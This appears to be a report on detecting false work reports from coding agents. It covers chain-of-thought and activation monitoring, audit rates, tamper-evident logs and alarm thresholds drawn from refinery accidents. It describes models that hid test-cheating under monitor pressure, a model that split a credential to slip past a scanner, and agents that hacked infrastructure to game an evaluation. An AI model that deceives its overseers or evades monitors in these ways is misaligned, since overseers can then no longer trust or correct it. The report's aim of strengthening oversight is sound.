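*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned part of the vault problem into an experiment. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. One of its four datasets is a version of the vault in code. Short programs add, remove or replace a "diamond", and three measurements test whether it is there. In the simple, trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the other examples, all three sometimes indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone.

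The researchers trained detectors without labels showing which of the harder examples were fake. They then used AUROC to measure how well each detector ranked real successes above fake ones.

One of their methods resembles the alarm at the Toledo refinery, which sounds when two level instruments disagree. If the three measurements conflict, something like tampering has probably occurred. The researchers used these cases of failed tampering to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). They then applied the probe to cases where all three measurements agreed, to look for tampering that might have succeeded.

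This probe beat simpler methods on three of the four datasets, though it generally fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. No method came close to that detector on the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is actually correct. This dataset is the most similar to a coding agent's work report. The models were also small by current standards.

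A later study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), found similarly uneven results. Its detectors flagged unusual internal activity very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need further progress before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

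### Reading the agent's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This chain of thought is also telemetry that the agent writes, but the model uses it to solve the task rather than to report on its work. As long as training rewards only the outcome, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good to a reader.

Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch cheating. While OpenAI trained one of its most advanced models on coding tasks, the model found two widespread ways to pass tests without doing the work. GPT-4o, an older model used as the monitor, caught 95% of these cases when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when it could see just the actions.

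They then trained a smaller agent to pass the tests without setting off a monitor that read its reasoning. At first, the agent wrote more genuine solutions. With further training, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. Anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train strongly against the reasoning, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable or more expensive.

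Developers can apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward signal had access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, and that OpenAI appears to have avoided the problem.

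Ordinary training looks less harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning in 24 environments. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably make the reasoning less informative over two large training runs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. OpenAI points out that it studied only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

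*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) seems to conflict with OpenAI's result on length. It found that allowing longer responses in training made reasoning harder to monitor in most subject areas. But it used a very small model and varied the length during training, whereas OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, so both results could be right. Training on hard problems also reduced the gains in this study, perhaps because the model rarely found a correct answer to learn from.

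Cost is another source of pressure, because developers pay for every word of reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly and scored how well a reader could still monitor it. They based the score on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which assess whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Emmons and colleagues warn that the measures show how readable reasoning is by default, not whether it would stay readable if a model tried to evade a monitor.

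Anwar and colleagues also found a way to undo some of the damage. For each task, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output. They reward a piece of reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows it:

reward = log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output given each sampled piece of reasoning)),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 60% after its own reasoning and 20% on average across all the reasoning sampled for the task. The ratio is 3, so the reward is positive. If the reasoning makes no difference to the output, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. A further constraint makes it costly for the model to give its words private meanings.

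They applied this to a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. Before the extra training, the model cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating while wrongly flagging 3.9% of honest solutions. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

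A model might also disguise its reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested a simple version of this ability by telling 13 models, for example, to reason only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They complied slightly more often when told that someone was monitoring them. Following a style rule is only a proxy for hiding a plan, and OpenAI does not know why the compliance rates are low or whether they will stay low.

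The most practical finding for an overseer may be that follow-up questions improve detection. OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything "sketchy" and gave the monitor both the answer and the new reasoning behind it. The answers alone helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A team that wants to use this method needs to know whether its supplier shows the full reasoning or only a summary.

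### Reading the agent's activations

Activations are the only telemetry discussed here that isn't text the agent writes, so a probe could in principle detect a false report however well the agent words it.

*Telling FIBS* has the clearest demonstration. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that gave the same denial when only one had been trained to have the hidden goal they were denying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and no reader could have told them apart. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

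They also tested probes on agents doing long computer tasks, where some of the agents had been instructed to carry out a hidden side task. On one set of tasks the probe's AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. The gain is small, but a probe costs far less to run. These agents were following instructions, though, and the internal activations of an agent that conceals something for its own reasons might be different. The 163,016 training transcripts are also mostly artificial, and only 5.5% contain reasoning.

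Xu and colleagues built their system, MCAIR, specifically for work reports. At each step of a task, it records the activations at the last piece of text the model reads before writing. It combines the activations from the first step, which reflect what the user asked for, with those from the most recent steps and the step that produces the report. A simple probe turns the combination into a risk score. On three small open-weight models, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The best language model judge, which could read the agent's files and tool results, reached 0.83 to 0.84.

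MCAIR can intervene early because the risk score was often high before the agent had written its report. When the score passes a threshold, MCAIR instructs the agent to review what it has done and disclose any failure or substitute source. In tests where the prompt urged the agent not to give up, this reduced the rate of false completion claims by the model Qwen3-8B from 80.9% to 19.7%. A prompt that asked for honest reporting of failures achieved much of that improvement without a probe, reducing the rate to 33.1%. Combining the two reduced it to 9.8%. The prompt is the place to start because any team can change it.

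A probe can also have a high overall score and still miss many misleading runs. The one in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a setting that flagged 2% of honest runs, it caught only 56.8% of misleading ones. *AgentDecept* also replayed the transcripts through a second model and probed that model's activations instead of the agents' own, so the result is closer to a judge's opinion than to a measurement of the agent's internal state.

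Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. If the payments team rents a closed model over the internet, it must rely on the developer to run a probe and share the result. If the developer trained the model to lower its probe score, the probe might also become unreliable, for the same reason that training against a monitor made the reasoning unreliable as evidence.

### How many reports to audit

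Whatever model it uses, the team can audit reports at random. Since their work on arms control in the 1960s, game theorists have studied how much auditing it takes to deter cheating. They model the problem as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

Let *g* be what an agent gains from an undetected false report and *L* what it loses if caught. The team audits a share *a* of reports, and an audit of a false report detects it with probability *d*. The agent's average gain from a false report is

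*g*(1 − *ad*) − *L* × *ad*.

This reaches zero when

*a* = *g* / [*d*(*g* + *L*)].

With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and audits that detect 80% of false reports, *a* is 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%. For the payments team, that is 25 of its 200 daily reports. Auditing slightly more than 25 would make a false report a losing choice. At ten minutes each, 25 audits take a little over four hours.

The required audit rate depends heavily on how much the agent loses when it is caught. If it loses only as much as it gains from an undetected false report, the team has to audit 62.5% of reports, or 125 a day. If it loses nothing, no amount of auditing is enough, because a team that audits every report still misses 20% of the false ones.

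Getting caught deters an agent only if it affects the agent's training or deployment. The developer might use audit results to give false reports lower scores in training, or the team might switch models or withdraw the agent's permission to change the refund code. If the team only corrects the report, the same model will probably report the same way tomorrow. Most customers can't retrain a model, so deterrence depends largely on whether developers learn of the failures and act on them.

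On average, audits at this rate would also catch only one of the day's ten false reports (10 × 12.5% × 80%). If the cause is carelessness, or a habit that nobody is training away, audits will keep missing about nine a day, and the team will need the automatic comparisons with logs and payment records to find them.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell which reports the team will audit. The team should therefore decide whether to audit each report after it arrives, using a random number the agent can't see. If the team audits only reports filed on weekday mornings, an agent that recognises the pattern can file false reports in the afternoon without being audited.

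A fixed blind spot in the audits has the same effect. An 80% detection rate could mean that auditors have an 80% chance of catching any given false report, or that they always catch four types and never catch a fifth. In the second case, nothing deters the fifth type, and training on the audit results would favour it. This is a practical form of the learnable mistakes in the proof by Friedl and colleagues. The team can reduce the problem by varying its audit methods and auditors.

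The team also has an incentive to stop auditing. Suppose each undetected false report eventually causes 200 minutes of repair work. When 5% of reports are false, a 10-minute audit saves only 8 minutes on average (5% × 80% × 200). If the team stops, the agent gains from false reports again. If the team audits only when auditing seems worth the time, the equilibrium is 6.25% of reports false, the level at which an audit saves as much time as it takes. A harsher penalty would reduce the number of audits needed to hold the agent at that level, but wouldn't lower the level itself. To get below 6.25%, the team has to fix its audit rate in advance and keep to it even in weeks when audits find nothing.

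### Logs the agent cannot rewrite

If an agent can edit its own tool log, its overseer can't rely on that log alone to audit it. Operators at Natanz were in a similar position, because the same controllers ran the centrifuges and supplied the readings, so whoever took over the controllers controlled both.

The first precaution is to separate the agent from the software that records its tool calls. That software should run under an account the agent can't use, and should send each entry straight to another machine that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Some industrial plants enforce a similar separation with a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, so the plant can send readings out through it but nobody outside can send commands back in.

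Permissions can fail, however. Smyth and colleagues mention an incident in which agents meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The team therefore also needs a way to detect changes to a log, and can use a hash chain to do so. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different one. The logging software numbers each entry and computes its fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

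Suppose entry 41 records that a refund failed. If someone later changes "failed" to "completed", the fingerprint of entry 41 changes and no longer matches the one that went into entry 42. Deleting the entry breaks the chain in the same place. Someone with full control of the log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the team should regularly copy the latest one to a system that neither the agent nor the logging machine can alter. An auditor can then recompute the chain and check it against the copied fingerprints. If the team makes a copy every five minutes, only the entries since the last copy lack this protection.

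Engineers call such a log tamper-evident because it reveals changes without preventing them. It also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved the record of the successful push to the wrong repository unchanged. If an agent acts through a program that the logging software doesn't monitor, the action is missing from the log even though the chain remains intact.

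The team can look for missing actions by comparing the log with records kept elsewhere. If the card processor lists a refund that no logged tool call explains, something issued that refund without being logged. The logging software can also write a short entry every minute, even when the agent is idle, so that a gap in the log means a fault or interference. For an agent with access to customers' money, a gap of several minutes is a good reason to suspend that access until someone finds the cause.

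## Choosing what should raise an alarm and at what threshold

By now the payments team could have a dozen automatic checks running, from comparisons of reports with tool logs to a watch for gaps in the logs. It would be a mistake to let them all interrupt the overseer just because that is easiest. Control rooms made this mistake when computers replaced wired panels. Each alarm on a wired panel needed its own lamp and cable, so somebody had to justify adding it. In a modern control system, a single temperature sensor comes with about a dozen types of alarm that an engineer can switch on by ticking boxes, as Hollifield explains in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*.

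### Going through the alarms one by one

Engineers call the remedy alarm rationalization. Its two main references are ISA-18.2 and Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British guide usually known as EEMUA 191. The plant first writes down its rules for what qualifies as an alarm. A group that normally includes operators and process engineers then takes every existing or proposed alarm and records four things:

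- what could cause it;
- what will happen if nobody responds;
- what the operator should do;
- how much time the operator has to do it.

If the group can't name a response to an alarm, it deletes the alarm or turns it into a log entry. If no alarm limit would leave the operator enough time to respond, the plant needs an automatic safeguard.

Hollifield, a consultant who sits on the ISA-18 committee, says a group reviewing a plant's alarms usually cuts the number configured by 50–75%, even after adding missing ones. ISA-18.2 has required this review since 2009.

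The response is often the hardest part to fill in. Hollifield compares two alarms. For "Pump 412 should be running but has stopped", the response is obvious: restart the pump or start the spare. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets could come from too much flow in, too little flow out, or some combination of the two. The operator may have to study six flows before doing anything, and might handle only a few such alarms an hour. Writing "investigate" in the response column hides this difference. An alarm that only flags a work report as "suspicious" is like the tank alarm, while one that identifies the false claim and the record contradicting it is closer to the pump alarm.

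### An entry for a coding agent

Suppose the payments service charges all its subscribers in a batch at 6 p.m., and an agent reports during the afternoon that its fix for double charging is live. The team might write this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | A fix reported as live is not running |
| Condition | At 5 p.m., at least one server runs an older version than the one the agent reported |
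| Possible causes | The deployment failed; the agent pushed to the wrong branch; a server did not restart |
| Consequence if nobody responds | The batch charges some customers twice |
| Response | Postpone the batch, then deploy the correct version |
| Time available | 60 minutes, of which postponing the batch takes 5 |
| Priority | High |
| Source of the signal | The version number each server gives, which the agent cannot edit |

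The last row is an addition for agents. Without it, the team could approve an alarm that sounds whenever a work report contains the word "failed". That alarm passes the usual test because it has causes, a consequence, a response and a deadline. But on the day the agents reported ten of their 15 unfinished tasks as complete, it would not have sounded for any of the ten.

Status messages such as "Task complete" would not qualify as alarms. "This agent has been running for two hours" could become an alarm if the team decides that someone should respond by checking whether the agent is stuck. Until then, the message belongs in a log.

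### Which permission prompts would survive

Ignoring a permission prompt is usually safe, because the agent waits. The harm comes from approving a bad request, so for each prompt the team has to record what would happen if the overseer did that, and ask whether the overseer could recognise a bad request from what the prompt shows.

Requests to read a project file, run the test suite or edit code on the agent's own branch fail this test, because the overseer would almost always agree and the team can undo a bad edit. A written rule can allow these actions without anyone's approval. Requests that pass the test include those to delete records from the live database, issue a refund above a set amount or deploy new code shortly before the evening batch.

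Installing a software package is harder to classify. A malicious package could do serious damage, but few overseers could identify one by its name, so most couldn't make an informed decision when prompted to approve an installation. An automatic check against a list of approved packages would probably protect the team better.

OpenAI has similarly cut the number of approval prompts in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox (the restricted area in which the coding agent works). Most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of the rest, and according to OpenAI, sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than when the user approves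 actions manually. If the reviewer's decisions are about right, nearly all of those manual prompts were for harmless actions. OpenAI says the mode still catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped, so it may miss some.

Each prompt also covers only a single action, a weakness that better selection can't fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its command. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the whole credential never reached the scanner. Someone approving the steps one at a time could have found each of them acceptable. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and the user then decides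 whether to continue. In the payments team's terms, the condition would be an agent that keeps seeking access it has been refused, and the response would be to read the session and then resume or end it.

### Keeping high priority rare

Both references recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The team sets each alarm's priority based on the severity of the consequence and the time available to respond. HSE says a barrage of alarms lasted five hours before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery. Investigators found that 87% of the 2,040 configured alarms there had high priority, so the label could hardly help anyone decide what to deal with first.

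A monitor's confidence should not determine an alarm's priority. A 95% chance that an agent miscounted the files in a summary is still low priority, while a 10% chance that tonight's batch will charge customers twice is high priority. The team should also assign priorities itself instead of letting agents rate their own problems, since an agent that overstates its success may understate the urgency of a failure.

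### Hits, misses and false alarms

The version alarm compares two numbers, so it will rarely be wrong, but most monitors of work reports have to judge from uncertain evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, sorts such judgements into four outcomes. The monitor can flag a false report (a hit) or fail to flag it (a miss), and it can flag a sound report (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent.

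Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the payments team's seriously false reports and flags 10% of the sound ones. In a day, it catches nine of the ten false reports and flags 19 of the 190 sound ones. The overseer therefore gets 28 alarms, of which nine are real. This share, 9/28 or 32%, is the monitor's predictive value.

In general, if *h* is the share of false reports the monitor catches, *f* the share of sound reports it flags, and *b* the share of all reports that are false, the predictive value is

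*hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

Now suppose better agents reduce the number of seriously false reports to one in 200. The same monitor catches an average of 0.9 false reports a day and flags about 20 of the 199 sound ones, so its predictive value falls to about 4%. The monitor works as well as before, but the overseer gets about 21 alarms a day, and on some days none of them is real.

In both cases, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. With ten false reports a day, 172 reports raise no alarm, and only one is seriously false. An overseer who knew this could skip most of those 172 with little risk, as long as the monitor's misses don't cluster in the refund code.

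### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors give each report a score for how suspicious it looks, and the team chooses the score at which an alarm sounds. In the simplest model, the scores of sound reports form a bell curve, and those of false reports form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

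where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the team's monitor, *d*′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. Moving the threshold leaves *d*′ as it is and trades misses for false alarms.

The table shows four settings of this monitor on a day with ten false reports. The last column is based on the audit example, where a check takes ten minutes and finds 80% of the false reports it examines, and each undetected false report leads to 200 minutes of repairs.

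| Sound reports flagged | False reports caught | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 8 | 76% | 18.8 hours |
| 5% | 82% | 18 | 46% | 14.4 hours |
| 10% | 90% | 28 | 32% | 14.0 hours |
| 20% | 96% | 48 | 20% | 15.7 hours |

The 10% setting is the cheapest of the four, although two thirds of its alarms are false. As in the audit example, a report is worth checking whenever the chance that it is false exceeds 6.25%, so a low predictive value alone is not a reason to raise the threshold. But the 28 checks would take the overseer four hours and 40 minutes, and at the 20% setting the checks would fill the eight-hour day.

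When only one report in 200 is false, the best setting changes. Without a monitor, the team would spend an average of 200 minutes a day on repairs. At the 10% setting, checks and repairs together take 264 minutes, so the team would be better off without the monitor. At the 1% setting, they take about 131 minutes. The team should therefore raise the threshold as its agents improve, and to know when, it has to keep measuring how often their reports are false.

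The time lost to a mistake also differs between kinds of work. If an undetected false report about the refund code led to 2,000 minutes of repairs, the 20% setting would be better than the 10% one. The team might reasonably use the 20% setting for the refund code and one that raises far fewer alarms for internal documentation.

OpenAI appears to have chosen differently for two of its systems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated code review as one of several ways to check what coding agents produce. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI preferred to let its reviewer miss some defects so that developers would keep trusting its comments. For the monitor that pauses long sessions, OpenAI started with a deliberately cautious version and later tuned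 it to interrupt less. The difference makes sense because tests or a human reviewer may still find a bug the code reviewer missed, whereas an agent that has escaped its sandbox may already have done something irreversible.

If training rewards an agent for avoiding alarms, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, its false reports may score just below the threshold. The hit rate would then fall while the false alarm rate stayed the same. Only better evidence protects against this, because it separates the scores of false reports from those of true ones. A monitor that compares versions on the servers has a far larger *d*′ than one that judges the wording of a report.

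### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The costs in the table assume that the overseer checks every alarm, but operators sometimes check none. Before the 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, which killed five workers, the day driller and the night driller had each switched off the entire alarm system. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from the oil and gas producers' association, says that the system would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, which probably explains the drillers' decision. Leaving the alarms on might not have saved the workers, since US investigators concluded that most of the alarms would not have been warning of the gas entering the well.

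Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Shlomo Breznitz described his experiments on it in a 1984 book. His volunteers were expecting an electric shock, which the experimenters then cancelled. When the threat came again, the volunteers' heart rates and other signs of fear rose less. This shows that a false alarm weakens the emotional effect of the next warning, but not necessarily the response to it, because an operator can act on an alarm calmly.

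In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured how often people responded to alarms while working on a main task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so those whose alarms were real a quarter of the time answered about a quarter of them. The rest tended to answer all or none.

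If the payments overseer behaved this way and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, the best threshold would change again. At the 10% setting, the overseer would answer 32% of the alarms and deal with about three of the day's ten false reports. At the 1% setting, the monitor catches only six false reports, but the overseer would answer 76% of the alarms and so deal with more of them, between four and five.

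In 2001, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both. False alarms could therefore take away the main benefit of the payments team's monitor, which is that the overseer can leave 172 reports unread.

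Also in 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies of imperfect alarms and diagnostic aids. People performed steadily better as the aid became more reliable, and below about 70% reliability they did worse with the aid than without it. This figure is easy to misapply because reliability here generally means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including when it stays silent. The payments team's monitor judges 90% of reports correctly whether ten are false or one is, but its predictive value is 32% with ten false reports and 4% with one. The monitor is well worth having in both cases by the 70% rule, but by the calculation of costs it is worse than nothing when only one report is false, unless the team raises the threshold.

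The best-known test in real work found no harmful cry wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts from a system that warns US air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more real alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

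The two kinds of evidence probably conflict because controllers can check an alert more easily than most laboratory participants can. Controllers see the aircraft on radar and know what instructions they have given, so a glance may be enough to dismiss a false alert. Participants in laboratory studies often have little to go on besides the alarm, or have to leave another task to check it. A field study in a children's hospital fits this explanation, since a nurse outside the room can't tell from the sound alone whether the patient is in trouble. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses to patient monitors, and found that nurses responded more slowly when the previous two hours had brought more alarms that needed no action. On the ordinary ward, 99% of alarms were of that kind. The study was observational, though, so busier periods may account for some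 of the delay.

An overseer with twenty agents is closer to the nurse than to the controller, because checking an alarm means stopping other work and opening a tool log that may run to hundreds of entries. The team can make alarms quicker to check by including the evidence in them. "The report says version 212 is live; two servers are running 211" takes a few seconds to confirm, while "possible unfaithful claim, score 0.83" could take ten minutes. If the explanation for the controllers' behaviour is right, an overseer could tolerate far more false alarms when the alarms include the evidence.

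### What AI developers report about their own alarms

Several AI developers now monitor the agents that work inside their companies, and Anthropic has published the most figures. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two language-model monitors that review agents' sessions afterwards. One flags 1.2% of the traffic it reviews, and the other flags about 1%. A further filter drops 95% of the second monitor's flags. People read about 50 sessions a week.

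*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the same model's system card, suggests how rare real problems are. Agents got around a restriction and gave a helper excessive permissions in fewer than 0.01% of their responses each. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. If these percentages refer to roughly the same traffic as the 1% flag rate, at most two flags in a hundred can concern any of these four problems. The filter could raise that share to about 40 in a hundred if it never dropped a real case.

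The filter does drop some sessions that people should see. Anthropic mixed five sessions from a practice attack into a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four. With only five sessions, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which an agent had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a person. Anthropic thinks this was because the filter concentrates on signs of more dangerous behaviour, and says it would have liked to see both. This looks like a failure of rationalization more than of detection, since nobody had made accidental mass deletion a condition that required a human response.

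The same update includes an example of the trade between hits and false alarms. Anthropic changed the second monitor so that it reasons in writing before it decides. In 69 test runs in which the agent had carried out a side objective, the monitor caught 93%, up from 70%. But it also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, though the two traffic figures come from different periods. Both versions caught almost nothing against the best evasion strategy that a METR tester devised, so the high hit rates apply only to agents that don't know how to avoid the monitor.

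Some sessions never reach a monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, says that Anthropic still samples only 0.2% of some tool-using traffic. If each exchange is sampled independently, the monitor has an 18% chance of seeing any part of a 100-exchange session. The commentary also describes helper agents that ran outside monitoring and deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the deletions because the jobs were missing.

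The most extreme ratio comes from a search for past incidents. After finding that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find the four incidents.

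Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

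Other developers have published less. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding-agent tasks, and that most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. It does not give the number of alerts. It measures monitoring by the share of traffic covered, the share of misbehaviour caught and the time to respond, none of which would show how many false alarms reviewers handle.

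None of these accounts divides alerts by severity or gives the share that reviewers confirmed, so outsiders can't compare them with the 80/15/5 split or calculate a predictive value. The nearest figure comes from ZenML, which reports that OpenAI developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments made by the company's code reviewer. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how well such monitoring works from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. It recommends that companies report what share of simulated attacks reaches a human reviewer, and what share of those the reviewer escalates.

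The second number matters because reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic doesn't say whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers sceptical, but it is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

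Counting every dismissed alarm as false would therefore understate a monitor's predictive value. Suppose the payments overseer dismisses 19 alarms a day, or 95 in a working week, and a colleague rechecks a random 20 of those 95. If three are real, the overseer is probably dismissing about 14 real alarms a week. Raising the threshold to get rid of "false" alarms would then be the wrong response.

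## Keeping the number of alarms within what a person can handle

The last section assumed that alarms arrive one at a time and that the overseer can handle each in turn. In a plant, they often arrive together because one fault disturbs many measurements. Engineers call it an alarm flood when more alarms arrive in a given period than one person can handle, commonly more than ten in ten minutes.

### Floods at Milford Haven and Toledo

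In the last 10.7 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven, the refinery's two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. The priority labels gave them little help. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut. Any evidence that this reading was wrong was mixed in with hundreds of other messages.

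The alarm flood before the 2022 fire at the Toledo refinery was slower but lasted much longer. The CSB counted 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. From 7 a.m., only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. After the night shift took over at about 4:50 p.m., the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms per ten minutes.

The alarm for a high level in the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was high priority and coloured accordingly, but a control room operator didn't radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm for a higher level. In the meantime the console had received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. One operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

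The most frequent alarm of the evening pointed to the cause. At 5:41 an operator had opened a valve that sent naphtha to a neighbouring unit, and the naphtha overflowed from there towards the drum. The line between that unit and the drum normally carried only gas. Its high-flow alarm sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve stayed open until 7:04, 18 minutes after the fire started.

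Many of the alarms were repeats. Between 5:30 and 6:45 the console received 765 alarms from 203 different sources, and six of those sources produced 47.2% of the total. Two common settings reduce repeats:

- With a deadband, an alarm that sounds at 80% clears only when the level falls to, say, 77%. A level that wavers between 79% and 81% then sounds it once instead of dozens of times.
- With an on-delay, the alarm sounds only if the condition lasts for a set time. An off-delay makes it wait before it clears.

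CSB concluded that fuller use of these settings would have made the alarm flood more manageable and could have allowed the operators to stop the naphtha. That seems right, but even if each of the 203 sources had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes.

### What a monthly average hides

ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. In a 30-day month, 1% is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target with one seven-hour flood a month, even if all of it fell on one operator's shift.

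CSB's figures for the Toledo console show how little the longer averages say about a bad day:

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% |
| July (startup) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September, the day of the fire | 254.50 | 68.75% |

The flood on 20 September was long enough to break the monthly target by itself, but a monthly report would have shown this too late to help. For about four hours that day, the console received more than 50 alarms every ten minutes. Those four hours alone would have used only a little over half of the month's allowance.

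The CSB has asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for the number of alarm floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak alarm rate. A team overseeing agents could record the same four measures. The payments overseer works about 168 hours a month, so a target of limiting floods to 1% of that time would permit a single flood of an hour and 40 minutes, which could cover the whole hour before the evening batch.

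### How fast alarms can come before people fall behind

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes appears in ISA-18.2, in BP's own rules and in guidance from the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group. EEMUA 191 treats fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as "very likely to lead to the operator abandoning use of the system".

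EEMUA's goal for normal running is less than one alarm every ten minutes, which plants have often missed. Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed British plants for HSE in the 1990s and found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes, a rate EEMUA considers likely to be excessive. A later ASM Consortium study of 37 consoles found an average of 2.3.

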